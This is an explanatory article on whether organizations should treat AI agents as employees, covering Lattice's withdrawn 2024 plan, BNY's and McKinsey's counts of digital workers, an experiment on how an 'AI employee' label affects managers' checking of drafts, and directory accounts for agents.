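# Managing AI agents as a digital workforce inside organizations

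## What it means to treat an AI agent as an employee

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting in other systems. Software that opens an invoice, finds the matching order in the purchasing system and fills in a payment form is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to dispute the invoice is not. Large companies have adopted agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

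Organizations can run AI agents like any other software, but some treat them as staff. They give an agent a job description, an account in the company directory (the system that lists accounts and controls what each can access), a human manager and sometimes a box on the org chart. Vendors call such agents "digital workers" or "AI employees". A more neutral term is the employee framing, which covers any way of describing or recording an agent as a member of staff.

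Arguments about the practice often go wrong at the start, because "AI employee" runs together four things that an organization can adopt separately.

### Four things in one phrase

A hypothetical case helps to keep them apart. Suppose a company has an agent that handles 400 supplier invoices a day. For each one the agent reads the document, looks up the purchase order, compares the amounts, checks the supplier's bank details and prepares a payment. It makes a mistake in 2% of them, which comes to 8 a day, or 40 in a five-day week. It may prepare payments but not release them: a person in the finance department does that. The company might treat this agent as an employee in any of these ways:

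- It can give the agent a label, such as "accounts payable associate", and count it when someone asks how large the team is.
- It can enter the agent in a record, such as the org chart or the HR system of record (the database that an organization treats as authoritative on its staff, their roles and their reporting lines).
- It can grant the agent access, meaning an account of its own that opens the invoice mailbox and the accounting system.
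- It can give the agent authority to complete an act without anyone's approval. The invoice agent has no such authority over the release of money.

An organization can do any one of these without the others. The finance team can call the agent an associate while the HR database has no record of it. HR can put it on the org chart weeks before the IT department grants it any permissions. Business software ordinarily has access without the label, and so do many agents. *When the AI agent joins the org chart*, an article Brodsky wrote for IBM, describes agents in IBM's procurement department that scan contracts and flag compliance risks while people make the final decisions. Brodsky notes in passing that agents are not employees.

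A company can also give an agent authority without treating it as an employee in other ways. It could let the invoice agent release small payments under a clerk's login, with no account, record or title of its own. This would be a bad idea, since nobody could later tell the agent's actions from the clerk's. Consumers already think about giving agents authority without hiring them. In a McKinsey survey of retail bank customers, 72% of those who use AI would let a banking agent carry out one financial task, but they would cap what it could approve by itself at $500 (Reuters, *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, November 2026).

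The damage the eight daily mistakes can do depends on the agent's access and authority. Currently, an invoice with the wrong bank details results in an incorrect draft payment, which is not sent until a person releases it. If the agent had authority to release payments, the same eight mistakes would go out as incorrect payments. A new job title or a box on the org chart does not change this. The label could still matter indirectly if it made the person releasing payments check less carefully, or made colleagues blame the agent for mistakes that person let through. Whether it does is an empirical question that the definitions cannot settle.

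### Accountability, oversight and liability

Accountability, oversight and liability are also distinct, though people on both sides of the argument use the words interchangeably. The person or body accountable for an outcome must explain it and can be made to bear its consequences. Oversight is what people do before or during the work to check, correct or stop an agent. Liability is the legal obligation to pay compensation or face a penalty when the work does harm.

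Suppose the invoice agent prepares a payment to the wrong bank account and the clerk releases it. The clerk was responsible for oversight. The head of accounts payable, who decided that one clerk could check 400 drafts a day, may have to explain the loss to the finance director. The unpaid supplier will pursue the company, regardless of its org chart. One bad payment can therefore involve three different parties, and a company may have planned carefully for only one of them.

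An agent cannot fully occupy any of these positions. It can help with oversight, for instance by flagging an odd invoice, but it cannot bear consequences in the sense that accountability requires. A company can fix the fault by reconfiguring the agent or switching it off, but that doesn't settle who answers for the loss. Mindy Shoss, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, told Brodsky that accountability "doesn't mean the same thing with AI as it does with humans". She expects companies to evaluate people who work with agents as they evaluate senior leaders who supervise junior ones. On that view, accountability moves up to the nearest human, and the practical problem is making sure everyone knows who that is.

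This was, at least in retrospect, the purpose of the best-known attempt to put agents on the books.

### Lattice, July 2024

Lattice sells software that HR departments use for employee records, goals and performance reviews. On 9 July 2024, its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, announced in a post titled *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment of AI* that Lattice would be the first company to give digital workers official employee records (Franklin, 2024). Customers would onboard and train these workers and assign them goals, performance metrics, "appropriate systems access, and even a manager", just as they would for any person.

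That passage includes a label, a record and a grant of access, but leaves out authority. A careful customer would most want to know what a digital worker was allowed to do without asking anyone, and could not have learned that from the post.

The post included sample screens. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, they showed several people and one digital worker reporting to the same manager, with the software clearly marked as AI and assigned its own sales goals. The digital worker was Piper, a sales agent from another vendor, whose website credits "her" with all the skills of a company's best sales representative. As evidence of demand, Franklin wrote that over half of Lattice's community of more than 22,000 HR leaders were already planning to hire digital workers. She did not say how many of them had answered, and a vendor's poll of its own community is weak evidence anyway.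 She also listed questions she could not answer, including how companies would measure a digital worker and what its arrival meant for people's jobs.

Readers on LinkedIn objected to Franklin's post. The press most often quoted the reply from Sawyer Middeleer, chief of staff at Aomni, a company that itself builds AI for sales teams. *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan* (Rogelberg, 2024), published in *Fortune*, reproduced his comment: "Treating AI agents as employees disrespects the humanity of your real employees." Worse, in his view, it implied that Lattice saw people as resources to measure against machines. Many others pointed to the company tagline Franklin had used to end the post: "Lattice. Because people."

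On 12 July, three days after the announcement, Lattice dropped the idea. In a note now at the top of the post, the company says that the idea had raised questions "that have no answers yet" and that it "will not further pursue digital workers in the product". The criticism continued for a while. Tom Smith, an organizing director at the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, told 404 Media that the stunt was unsurprising from a company that had laid off 100 workers the year before. Those layoffs, in January 2023, cut 15% of the staff, according to Rogelberg. 404 Media also raised the practical objection that nobody had explained how a manager would compare an agent's results with a person's, or whether an agent's bad quarter would lower the reviews of its human teammates.

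Franklin's withdrawn plan offered AI workers no rights, although *Fortune*'s headline described it as a plan to grant them. Employers impose records, sales targets and managers on their staff, and a digital worker could have all three without having any rights. But Franklin had called the digital worker an employee, and many readers inferred that it would have rights too.

Franklin defended herself the following month in *Lattice CEO explains 'big misunderstanding' over AI rollout*, telling HR Brew, "The big misunderstanding was that AI is human." She said Lattice had been building a separate type of record for AI tools, which the org chart would show in a different colour from people. The aim was to make each tool's goals public and show which human was responsible for overseeing it.

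This defence is better than Franklin's critics allowed. The sample screens from July marked Piper as AI, so the distinction between people and software was not added later, and the original post promised every digital worker a manager. But in July the manager was mentioned only at the end of a list, after the word "even". If the purpose was to name the responsible human, that should have been the headline. Franklin also said that the intent was both "to hold AI accountable" and to have a human "directly in charge and accountable for that AI", but only the second is possible. A record that names a human gives a company someone to ask, whereas one that implies the software will answer for itself leaves the company worse off than having no record.

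### The practice returns

Lattice dropped its product, but other companies took up the idea. Workday, another HR software company, now sells a register of agents. Two large employers have publicly gone further, though they describe quite different practices in similar terms.

BNY, a New York bank, runs what it calls "digital employees". Microsoft, one of the bank's main technology suppliers, describes them in its May 2026 case study *The making of a frontier firm* as "super agents", each built from several agents. Each digital employee has its own login, an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory, and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and checks the results. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) adds email addresses and performance reviews. They have no names, according to Picker and Shah's CNBC report *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026).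 Rachel Lewis, a manager quoted in that report and then head of payment operations, oversaw nine of them along with thousands of people.

BNY has given its AI agents the label, record and access of an employee, but it has been much slower to give them authority. Its first digital employee for payments has one narrow job. It reads a vendor's address on a cross-border transaction, queries a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, validates the country code, and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Another drafts replies to clients who ask why a transfer has not settled, and a human manager checks each draft. An agent can also find a software flaw and write a patch, but the patch then goes to a manager for approval (HR Grapevine, 2025). BNY assigns each copy of a digital employee to one team so that none can see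 information from across the bank.

The invoice agent closely resembles that payments agent, and BNY's caution shows that a company can use much of the vocabulary of employment for its agents and still keep a person involved in the step where money moves.

The number of digital employees at BNY grew fast and then levelled off. Axios reported over 100 in October 2025, and InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) counted 134 in February 2026, beside about 48,100 human staff. In May, *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, a post by the analyst firm Forrester, gave more than 130, up from 70 less than a year before, and Microsoft gave "nearly 140". In October 2026 the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, put the number of AI agents at work in the bank at about 400. That figure counts agents rather than digital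 employees, so it does not show that the digital workforce has tripled since May. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* lists "individual agents, AI solutions and digital employees" separately, and the bank builds each digital employee out of several agents, so it will have more agents than digital employees.

McKinsey's global managing partner, Bob Sternfels, told *Harvard Business Review* that when people ask how many the firm employs, he answers 60,000, made up of "40,000 humans and 20,000 agents" (Ignatius, 2026, *We Want to Make Ourselves Better*). A year and a half earlier, he said, the firm had the same number of people and only 3,000 agents. International Business Times UK's *The 50/50 Future* gives his count as 25,000 agents and the same 40,000 people, with the two numbers expected to become equal.

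McKinsey has one agent for every two people, while BNY has one digital employee for roughly every 360. McKinsey may well use agents more heavily, but a gap that large suggests that the two firms are counting different things. BNY counts a bundle of software with an account, a number and a supervisor as one digital employee. In his interview with Ignatius, Sternfels did not say what McKinsey counts as one agent. He predicted that within 18 months one or more agents would "enable" every employee, a word that people use for equipment. Based on the interview, McKinsey's 20,000 agents are employees in name only, and the figure isn't comparable with another firm's until McKinsey defines what it counts.

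### Who gains from the framing, and who objects

Companies that sell agents have a fairly clear reason to present them as employees. A buyer offered a "sales representative" rather than a piece of software will compare its price with a salary, which is larger than the price of other software. Even buyers now make this comparison. Reuters cites a McKinsey estimate that banks' spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, could easily reach 20% of total labour costs. Microsoft, which sells BNY both cloud computing and AI assistants, has a related interest. Its case study calls Lewis an "agent boss", a phrase that makes buying more agents sound like a step in a manager's career.

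Treating agents as employees lets executives compare people and software for a job on a common scale. BNY is setting up a "Digital Employee Agency" to choose between an employee, a contractor and a digital employee for each business problem. The digital employees will have onboarding, scorecards and eventual offboarding. McKinsey counts its agents while also changing what it sells. Sternfels told Ignatius that about a third of the firm's revenue now comes from underwriting outcomes, with fees tied to results. A firm that charges for results has less reason to worry if clients notice that software did much of the work, and some reason to publicize it.

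The argument from control is more serious than the sales talk. HR departments already know how to bring a stranger into a company, train them, set them goals, bind them to confidentiality and manage their departure. Franklin asked HR Brew why companies should reinvent the wheel for AI. Some of these practices do apply to agents. A company that closes a leaver's accounts on the last day should do the same when it retires an agent, though many companies do this better for people. But software cannot sign a confidentiality agreement or fear the consequences of breaking one. The controls that seem to matter most at BNY also have little to do with employment, and the bank could apply them to something it called a script. It keeps each task narrow, limits access to one team, sends output to a human reviewer and puts every new agent through a sixteen-step approval process.

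The results that admirers of the framing cite also cannot show that giving the software an employee number helped. Microsoft reports that payment checks which once took five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) repeated the second figure in October, but it draws on the same case study. These gains may be real, but they come from a supplier describing its customer, with no comparison group, and even at face value they measure only what the software did. Forrester's evidence that BNY's approach is working includes the whole bank's growth in pre-tax income, which is a lot to attribute to 130 pieces of software.

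Middeleer's complaint about dignity is one of several objections from critics. Workers who hear "digital employee" also worry about their own jobs, with some reason. BNY told Axios that AI would not affect headcount, but four months later Picker and Shah found that people had done some of the digital employees' jobs the year before. The two claims are compatible, since the bank still hires thousands of people a year and can move staff to other work. But according to Microsoft, BNY is also preparing for a workforce shaped like a diamond instead of a pyramid, with fewer people at the base, who could reasonably find the word "colleague" insincere.

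Others think the framing oversells the software. Stephen Casper, who studies AI reliability at MIT, told Brodsky that AI coworkers are much further off than "lots of demos and hype would suggest". The models have improved a great deal since Lattice's announcement, and general remarks like this date quickly. But his point still partly holds at BNY, where a person reads the digital employees' emails before they go out, even though the bank has every incentive to show them off.

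The objection most relevant to accountability concerns what people assume when they see a manager's name on an agent's record, more than what the agent can do. Suppose the hypothetical company gives its invoice agent an employee number and lists the head of accounts payable as its manager. An auditor would then know whom to ask about a bad payment, but the eight faulty drafts a day would still go to the clerk who releases the money, who is not named in the record.

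## Deciding whether to call an agent an employee or list it on the org chart

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether calling an agent an employee makes people check its work less carefully. They gave managers identical documents to review and varied the description of who had drafted them. Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her co-authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm BCG. Their March 2026 draft is marked as preliminary. Journalists have widely cited the study as evidence that AI "employees" make the people around them careless.

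On average, the label made no detectable difference to how well managers checked the documents. It did seem to matter to managers whose companies already put agents on an org chart, who make up slightly under a quarter of the sample. A company deciding whether to list its own agents needs to know how reliable that finding is.

The paper's example is very similar to the invoice agent. A hypothetical AI employee called Heath Ledger matches invoices to purchase orders in a finance department, and has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It can schedule an invoice for the next payment run, but a human manager has to release the money.

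### How common the practice is

The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, most of them in the United States, whom they recruited through a commercial network of business experts. Of these, 31% said their organization's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company has AI agents on its "org and/or work charts".

These are shares of managers, not of companies, so one large employer could appear many times. The sample also leans towards people who already like the technology, since about four in five used generative AI at least weekly. The question about charts covers both org charts and work charts, and Deloitte's *The work chart vs. org chart* describes a work chart as a map of tasks and processes instead of people. A finance team that includes its invoice agent in a diagram of the payment process could truthfully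 answer yes without having listed the agent among its staff. The share with agents on an actual org chart could therefore be well below 23%.

### What the managers had to do

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The researchers randomly gave each manager one of three accounts of where the drafts came from:

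- **AI tool:** the manager had produced the drafts with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
- **AI employee:** the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's org chart.
- **Human employee:** the drafts came from Alex, a person with the same six months on the team, the same reporting line and the same place on the chart.

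The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flags that mark real errors. Recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer flags. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the clerk who releases the hypothetical company's payments gets 400 drafts in a day, including the usual eight faulty ones. She flags six drafts, and four of those are faulty. Her precision is 4/6, her recall is 4/8 and her F1 is 0.57. If she flagged all 400, her recall would be perfect, but her precision would be 2% and her F1 about 0.04. The managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average, and about 70% of their flags were correct.

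Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. Nearly all of them did when no tickets were at stake. The researchers learned little from this, so they asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. A manager who declined kept the tickets they had. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leadership.

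### No average effect, and a large one in a subgroup

The table gives the main results. In each pair of columns, the first shows the result for managers who were told that an AI tool had produced the drafts, and the second shows how the result differed for those who were told about ALEX-3.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Managers whose companies list agents: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
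|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

None of the average changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The human employee label made no difference to average accuracy either. This may be partly because some managers did not take in who had drafted the documents. About a quarter of those in the AI tool group could not correctly say afterwards, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

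Among managers whose companies list agents on the org chart, the AI employee label lowered accuracy, measured by F1, by a relative 16%. Half of these managers asked for another review of the AI tool's drafts, and nearly three quarters asked for one of ALEX-3's, a relative increase of 44%. Their accuracy did not fall in the same way when they believed a human employee had written the drafts. Among managers at other companies, the AI employee label had almost no effect on any of these outcomes.

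For the invoice agent, an effect of this size would be noticeable but modest. Recall in the subgroup fell from about 37% to 30%. If the clerk caught errors at those rates, she would stop about 15 of the 40 faulty drafts in a week when they came from a tool and 12 when they came from an "accounts payable associate", so about three more bad payments would go out each week. The bigger problem is that she would miss at least 25 under either name.

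### Why a label might change the checking

Wiles and colleagues propose that calling an agent an employee rather than a tool makes managers less likely to see its output as their own work. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards the draft as their own and expects to answer for its mistakes, whereas one who receives a draft from an employee is supervising someone else's work, and it seems natural to attribute the mistakes to that employee. They cite older research which found that people scrutinize a decision harder when they expect others to judge them for it. They also use a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve something, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who approves ALEX-3's budget keeps the formal authority, but the real authority shifts towards the software.

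Shifting blame to a human subordinate is tolerable because the subordinate can lose a bonus or a job. One manager told Wiles and colleagues in an interview that nobody was going to give the AI a bad review or withhold its pay, but "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". The researchers call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between who people feel is responsible for an error and who can be held to account for it.

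Press coverage tends to leave out the size of the label's effect. Managers at companies that list agents assigned 19% of the accountability to the AI system even when the researchers called it a tool, and about 27% when they called it an employee. A company that bans the word "employee" will therefore still have staff who blame the software. Managers who reviewed the human Alex's drafts gave 35% of the accountability to their team, which presumably included Alex. It is apparently normal for supervisors to assign about a third of the responsibility to others, but this becomes a problem when the recipient cannot be held accountable.

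The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the experiment tests only part of it. The researchers varied the label, not the feeling of responsibility, and asked about accountability after the managers had finished reviewing. Managers who felt less responsible may have checked less carefully, or managers who knew they had checked badly may have preferred to blame the software.

The rise in requests for another review may partly reflect managers' sound judgment of their own performance. Under the experiment's rules, asking for another review was the right choice for anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors, as the average manager had. The researchers also measured how often managers' choices matched their performance. In the companies that list agents, the AI employee label improved this match by about 17 points. Kropp, however, describes the requests as "passing the buck", which creates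 work for somebody else, in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026, *Fortune*). Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* quotes Wiles as saying, "They're just kind of kicking it down the road."

Escalation would still add work in a real finance department, where a colleague would have to do the second review. But a clerk who has missed most of the errors does better to ask for help than to sign off. Nobody carried out the second reviews, so it is unknown whether more or fewer errors would remain at the end of the process.

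### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The finding is based on few managers. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies that list agents, each of the three groups had about 60 of them. The accuracy results exclude another 100 managers who submitted nothing to score, which leaves about 55 from such companies per group.

The charts in the paper show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the customary 95%. The paper's argument depends on whether the label had a different effect at companies that list agents than at companies that do not. A 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from −0.16 to −0.01 for accuracy (F1) and from +8 to +42 points for escalation. For the accountability that managers assigned to themselves, it runs from −20 points to just above zero, and the interval for accountability assigned to the AI system also includes zero.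 The escalation result is the strongest and would probably survive a correction for having tested ten outcomes, but the accuracy result would not. The evidence is weakest for accountability, which gives the wedge its name.

When a study finds no effect on average but finds one in a subgroup, readers should ask whether the researchers planned to look there, because testing enough subgroups will produce an effect by chance. This team registered its trial on 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment began. The registry entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes as error detection, escalation, confidence, preferences about governance, and attitudes to AI. It does not mention org charts. The randomization balanced the groups by profession, by how often managers review others' work and by how often they use AI, but not by whether their companies list agents.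 The entry also does not list perceived accountability as an outcome, although the paper describes it as pre-registered. The detailed analysis plan, which is not public, may cover all of this. Until the researchers release it, it is safer to treat the subgroup result as promising but unconfirmed.

The paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but the year is almost certainly a slip. The registry lists the experiment as running from 9 to 16 January 2026, and the university's ethics exemption dates from December 2025.

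Three points support the result. The researchers asked about org charts in the initial survey, before anyone saw a label, so the label cannot have influenced the answers. They also explain why the pattern might be expected. Managers who see agents on the chart every week may take the idea of an "AI employee" seriously, while at a company that has none, the term is only a figure of speech. Finally, they checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could explain the result, and none of these reproduced the whole pattern.

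At companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, managers who heard about ALEX-3 assigned nearly 6 points less accountability to themselves and over 5 points more to the AI system. Managers at larger companies showed little or no such shift. Most companies that list agents are large, so size cannot explain the subgroup result. Either responsibility can also shift towards the software at companies that don't list agents on their org charts, or some of these subgroup differences are noise.

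#### What else the label carried

The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the AI tool group read that they had recently started using the tool themselves, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been on the team for six months. People would check a new tool more closely than a system with a six-month record, whatever its title. The results for the human Alex partly address this concern, because he had also been there six months and managers did not become less accurate when they reviewed his drafts. Even so, the experiment measures the combined effect of a name, a history, a reporting line and a place on the chart, so it cannot show which of them caused the harm.

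Companies that list agents also differ from the rest in more than industry and size. Their managers were more likely to say that leaders present AI as a teammate (51%, against 24% elsewhere). But they were also more likely to say that leaders present it as a tool (76% against 56%), and twice as likely to say that the company discourages its use (18% against 9%). A big company may well do all of these things in different departments. Or some respondents may tend to answer yes whatever the question, in which case some of the companies counted as listing agents do not list any.

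The researchers randomly assigned how the drafter was described, but not whether a company lists its agents on the org chart. Comparing the labels among managers whose companies list agents is still valid, but the reason for the result is uncertain. Wiles and colleagues think that listing agents makes the employee label credible, and that the credible label then weakens checking. If they are right, a company that puts its first agent on the chart will make its reviewers more vulnerable to the label. If companies that list agents simply have managers who respond differently, listing an agent will change little. The results don't show which explanation is right, and this matters because most organizations want to decide whether to list their agents.

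Other trials may help, but a large one now under way probably won't, because it does not compare "coworker" with a plainer name. The trial, registered as *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), is at a consulting firm whose staff will train agents on their own knowledge. It varies whether staff receive credit for the agents they create and whether the firm combines similar agents.

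### How the result grew in the retelling

Many readers will know the study for its finding that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed AI as an employee. BCG's summary of the team's *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues), gives this figure without mentioning that it comes from a subgroup, managers at companies that list agents on the org chart. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, repeats the 18% figure and the 44% rise in escalation as if they applied to all the managers. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* correctly limits the fall in accuracy to companies that list agents, but gives the escalation figure without that limit. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, states that the differences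 across the whole sample were insignificant.

| Account | Fall in accuracy | Whom the figure describes | Mentions the near-zero average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | 16% | Managers at companies that list agents | Yes |
| Kropp and colleagues | 18% | Managers in general | No |
| O’Donnell | 18% | Managers in general | No |
| Rogelberg | No figure | Managers in general | No |
| PYMNTS | 16% | Managers at companies that list agents | No |
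| Human Resources Director | 16% | Managers at companies that list agents | Yes |
| Krass | 16% | Managers at companies that list agents | Yes |

The 16% and the 18% probably describe the same result. The 16% is the fall in F1, which also counts false alarms. Recall, the share of errors caught, fell in the subgroup by 0.07 from 0.37, or about 19%, which rounding or a small revision could turn into 18%. The paper has been revised at least once. Its subtitle in March was "Evidence on Oversight and Accountability", but Human Resources Director refers to a July 2026 version subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". The weak statistics on accountability may explain the change, though that is a guess.

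The discrepancy over morale is more serious. Rogelberg reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7% more worried that AI would replace them and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use it. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security, and only the earlier survey covers trust. In that survey, managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate or employee tended to be more optimistic about it, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting. Managers whose leaders call AI a tool were also keen on it, but without the extra worry.

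That pattern is a correlation. Executives who speak of AI employees may also be planning to employ fewer people, and staff who notice those plans have reason to worry whatever the software is called. The March draft therefore doesn't show that the label itself frightens people, though the July version may contain an experimental result that the March draft lacks.

### What listing an agent is supposed to achieve

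People who recommend the practice hope for three benefits, and the experiment says something about each.

Listing agents on the org chart is meant to make them visible. Reworked, a trade publication on the digital workplace, argues that staff lose time working out how agents fit into their jobs, and that a chart shows them how. Chatterjee (2026), in *Should AI Employees Appear on Your Org Chart?*, goes further and says that visibility creates accountability. His company, Ema, sells "AI Employees", so he has an interest in the answer, although he also presents the opposing view that an org chart is a contract among humans. The experiment offers modest support for visibility. In the AI tool group, 76% of managers correctly remembered who had drafted the documents, compared with 13 points more among those who heard about ALEX-3. A name and a position are easier to remember than "an AI tool".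 But the managers who heard about ALEX-3 did not review the drafts any better, and some reviewed them worse.

A second hope is that putting agents on the chart will give each one a responsible human. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, makes the best general case for treating agents more like employees. He wants them to have defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while humans stay responsible for oversight and risk. These are sensible practices but, as with BNY's controls, none of them requires calling an agent an employee. *The Org Chart of the Future*, from SHRM, an association of HR professionals, recommends that organizations write a job description for an AI tool and even "interview" it before bringing it in, but they can do the same things without the label by writing a specification and running an acceptance test.

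The experiment also gives reason to doubt that a reporting line is enough. Managers in that group had just read that ALEX-3 was their direct report, but on average they felt no more responsible for its drafts than the managers who had used a tool. Those at companies that list agents felt less responsible. Wiles, quoted in Human Resources Director, recommends that a person own every agent and answer for what it does wrong. This takes more than a line on a chart, because the person has to know beforehand that they will be blamed.

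Finally, leaders hope that humanizing AI will make it feel less foreign to workers, so that they accept agents more readily. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, writing for the BCG Henderson Institute, note that leaders also expect it to signal ambition to investors and customers. In the experiment, the label did not increase managers' desire to adopt AI, but 89% of the AI tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. A more sceptical workforce might respond differently. The label did have one clear benefit, which the coverage has mostly ignored. A little pretend experience of managing an AI employee seems to make the idea less strange. In the AI tool group, 58% of managers said they would be comfortable managing one, and the share was 11 percentage points higher among those who had just "managed" ALEX-3.

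Comfort with having agents on an org chart was much lower, at only 35% of the AI tool group. ITPro's *Should workers prepare to become AI agent bosses?*, from September 2025, reports a similar pattern in a Workday study, in which 75% of employees were comfortable working alongside agents, but 30% would be comfortable with an agent as their manager and 24% with fully autonomous agents. These figures come from a vendor, and attitudes may have changed since. Still, people in both studies seem to object less to the software than to its position relative to their own. Krass quotes a manager from Wiles's interviews who thought that putting AI on the org chart was a good way to make people feel easily replaceable.

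Another manager told the researchers that when an agent called Kevin gets something wrong, colleagues ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" This is an anecdote, but it shows how giving an agent a name can lead people to blame the agent and stop before they ask the useful questions, which are who set it up and who approved its output.

### Four ways to record the invoice agent

The hypothetical company has a choice of four arrangements for its invoice agent, and it can combine some of them.

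A company can simply call the agent a tool. This is the safest wording to show the clerk who releases the payments. There is only thin evidence that "employee" would make her less careful, but there is none that it would make her more careful, and the wording is easy to change. The message should also make clear whose decision it is. "You are approving a payment that the invoice tool prepared" does this better than "Your associate has completed 400 invoices". But a company with dozens of tools soon loses track of what each one does and who looks after it if all it does is call them tools.

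A separate register solves that problem by listing each agent with its purpose, its access and the person responsible, without placing it among the staff. This is close to what Lattice's chief executive later said she had wanted. The experiment did not test a register, so the effect of a register on reviewers is unknown, but the clerk never needs to see it. It gives an auditor everything an org-chart entry would, and more. For most organizations, a register looks like the better default.

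A work chart can show who checks an agent's work, which neither a register nor an org chart does. An org-chart entry for the invoice agent would leave out the clerk. A work chart would show that the agent prepares the payment and the clerk releases it, so anyone can see where the checking happens and that one person does all of it. However, the survey asked about work charts and org charts in the same question, so if listing agents does make reviewers less careful, the data can't tell us whether work charts have the same effect.

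A full org-chart entry, with a title and a manager, is the hardest to justify on the evidence so far. Its advantage over a register is mainly symbolic, and the symbolism carries some risk. A company might still want one if, for example, its staff deal with the same agent every day and keep asking whom to complain to. Kropp told Rogelberg that his team advises against naming or listing agents only when nobody manages the change in behaviour that follows. One simple way to manage it is to give the agent a title on the chart but call it a "tool" on the approval screen.

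The company could also run its own test by labeling the agent a "tool" on some days and an "associate" on others, in random order, and having someone recheck the drafts to count what the clerk missed. To reliably detect a fall in recall from 37% to 30%, it would need about 1,400 faulty drafts. At 40 faulty drafts a week, that would take about 35 weeks, and the result would apply to only one clerk. A bank with hundreds of reviewers could get an answer in days.

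## Registering an agent in directory and HR systems

Before a company can register its invoice agent, it has to decide which account the agent will use. It may take a shortcut by letting the agent sign in as the clerk whose work it supports, or by giving it a service account, which is a login meant for software and often shared by several programs.

If an agent uses an employee's login or a shared account, the log can't serve as evidence of who did what. Suppose a payment goes to the wrong bank account and an auditor looks up who prepared it. If the agent used a clerk's login, the accounting system shows that the clerk both prepared and released the payment. She may have done both, or the agent may have prepared it. If she blames the agent, nobody can prove whether she is right. If the agent used a shared account, the log shows that "AP-service" prepared the payment, but the agent, an overnight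 import and an old script for finding duplicates all run as AP-service. More detailed logging would not help, because every extra line would carry the same name.

A borrowed login also brings the clerk's permissions with it. She can release money, so the agent could too, whatever its job description states.

Microsoft advises customers against giving an agent either a regular user account or a traditional "service principal", its directory's version of a service account. Besides the difficulty of attributing actions in the logs, it warns that sign-in rules written for people don't apply correctly to software, suspicious behaviour becomes harder to detect, and routine reviews of staff accounts can cut an agent off by mistake. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells the alternative, but the attribution problem is real.

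### Giving an agent its own account

Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's Entra directory, gives agents their own accounts. It is generally available.

An administrator who sets up the invoice agent starts with a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent. The blueprint records the kind's name, its publisher and the permissions that all its agents share. Microsoft gives the example of a "Sales Assistant Agent" that several sales teams deploy, such as one for North America and one for start-ups. Because these agents share a blueprint, an administrator can disable them all, or remove a permission from them all, in a single action. This would help if six subsidiaries discovered that their invoice agents were all misreading credit notes, though for a company with only one invoice agent the blueprint may seem like unnecessary paperwork.

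The administrator uses the blueprint to create an agent identity, which is the individual agent's account. It has a permanent identifier, a display name that people can change, and normally a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. It has no password or key of its own, so colleagues can't lend each other the agent's password. When the agent needs to open another system, the blueprint uses its own credentials to obtain a token, a short-lived digital pass, on the agent's behalf. Anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably act as every agent made from it, so Microsoft tells customers to use separate blueprints for agents that different teams run or that sit on different platforms.

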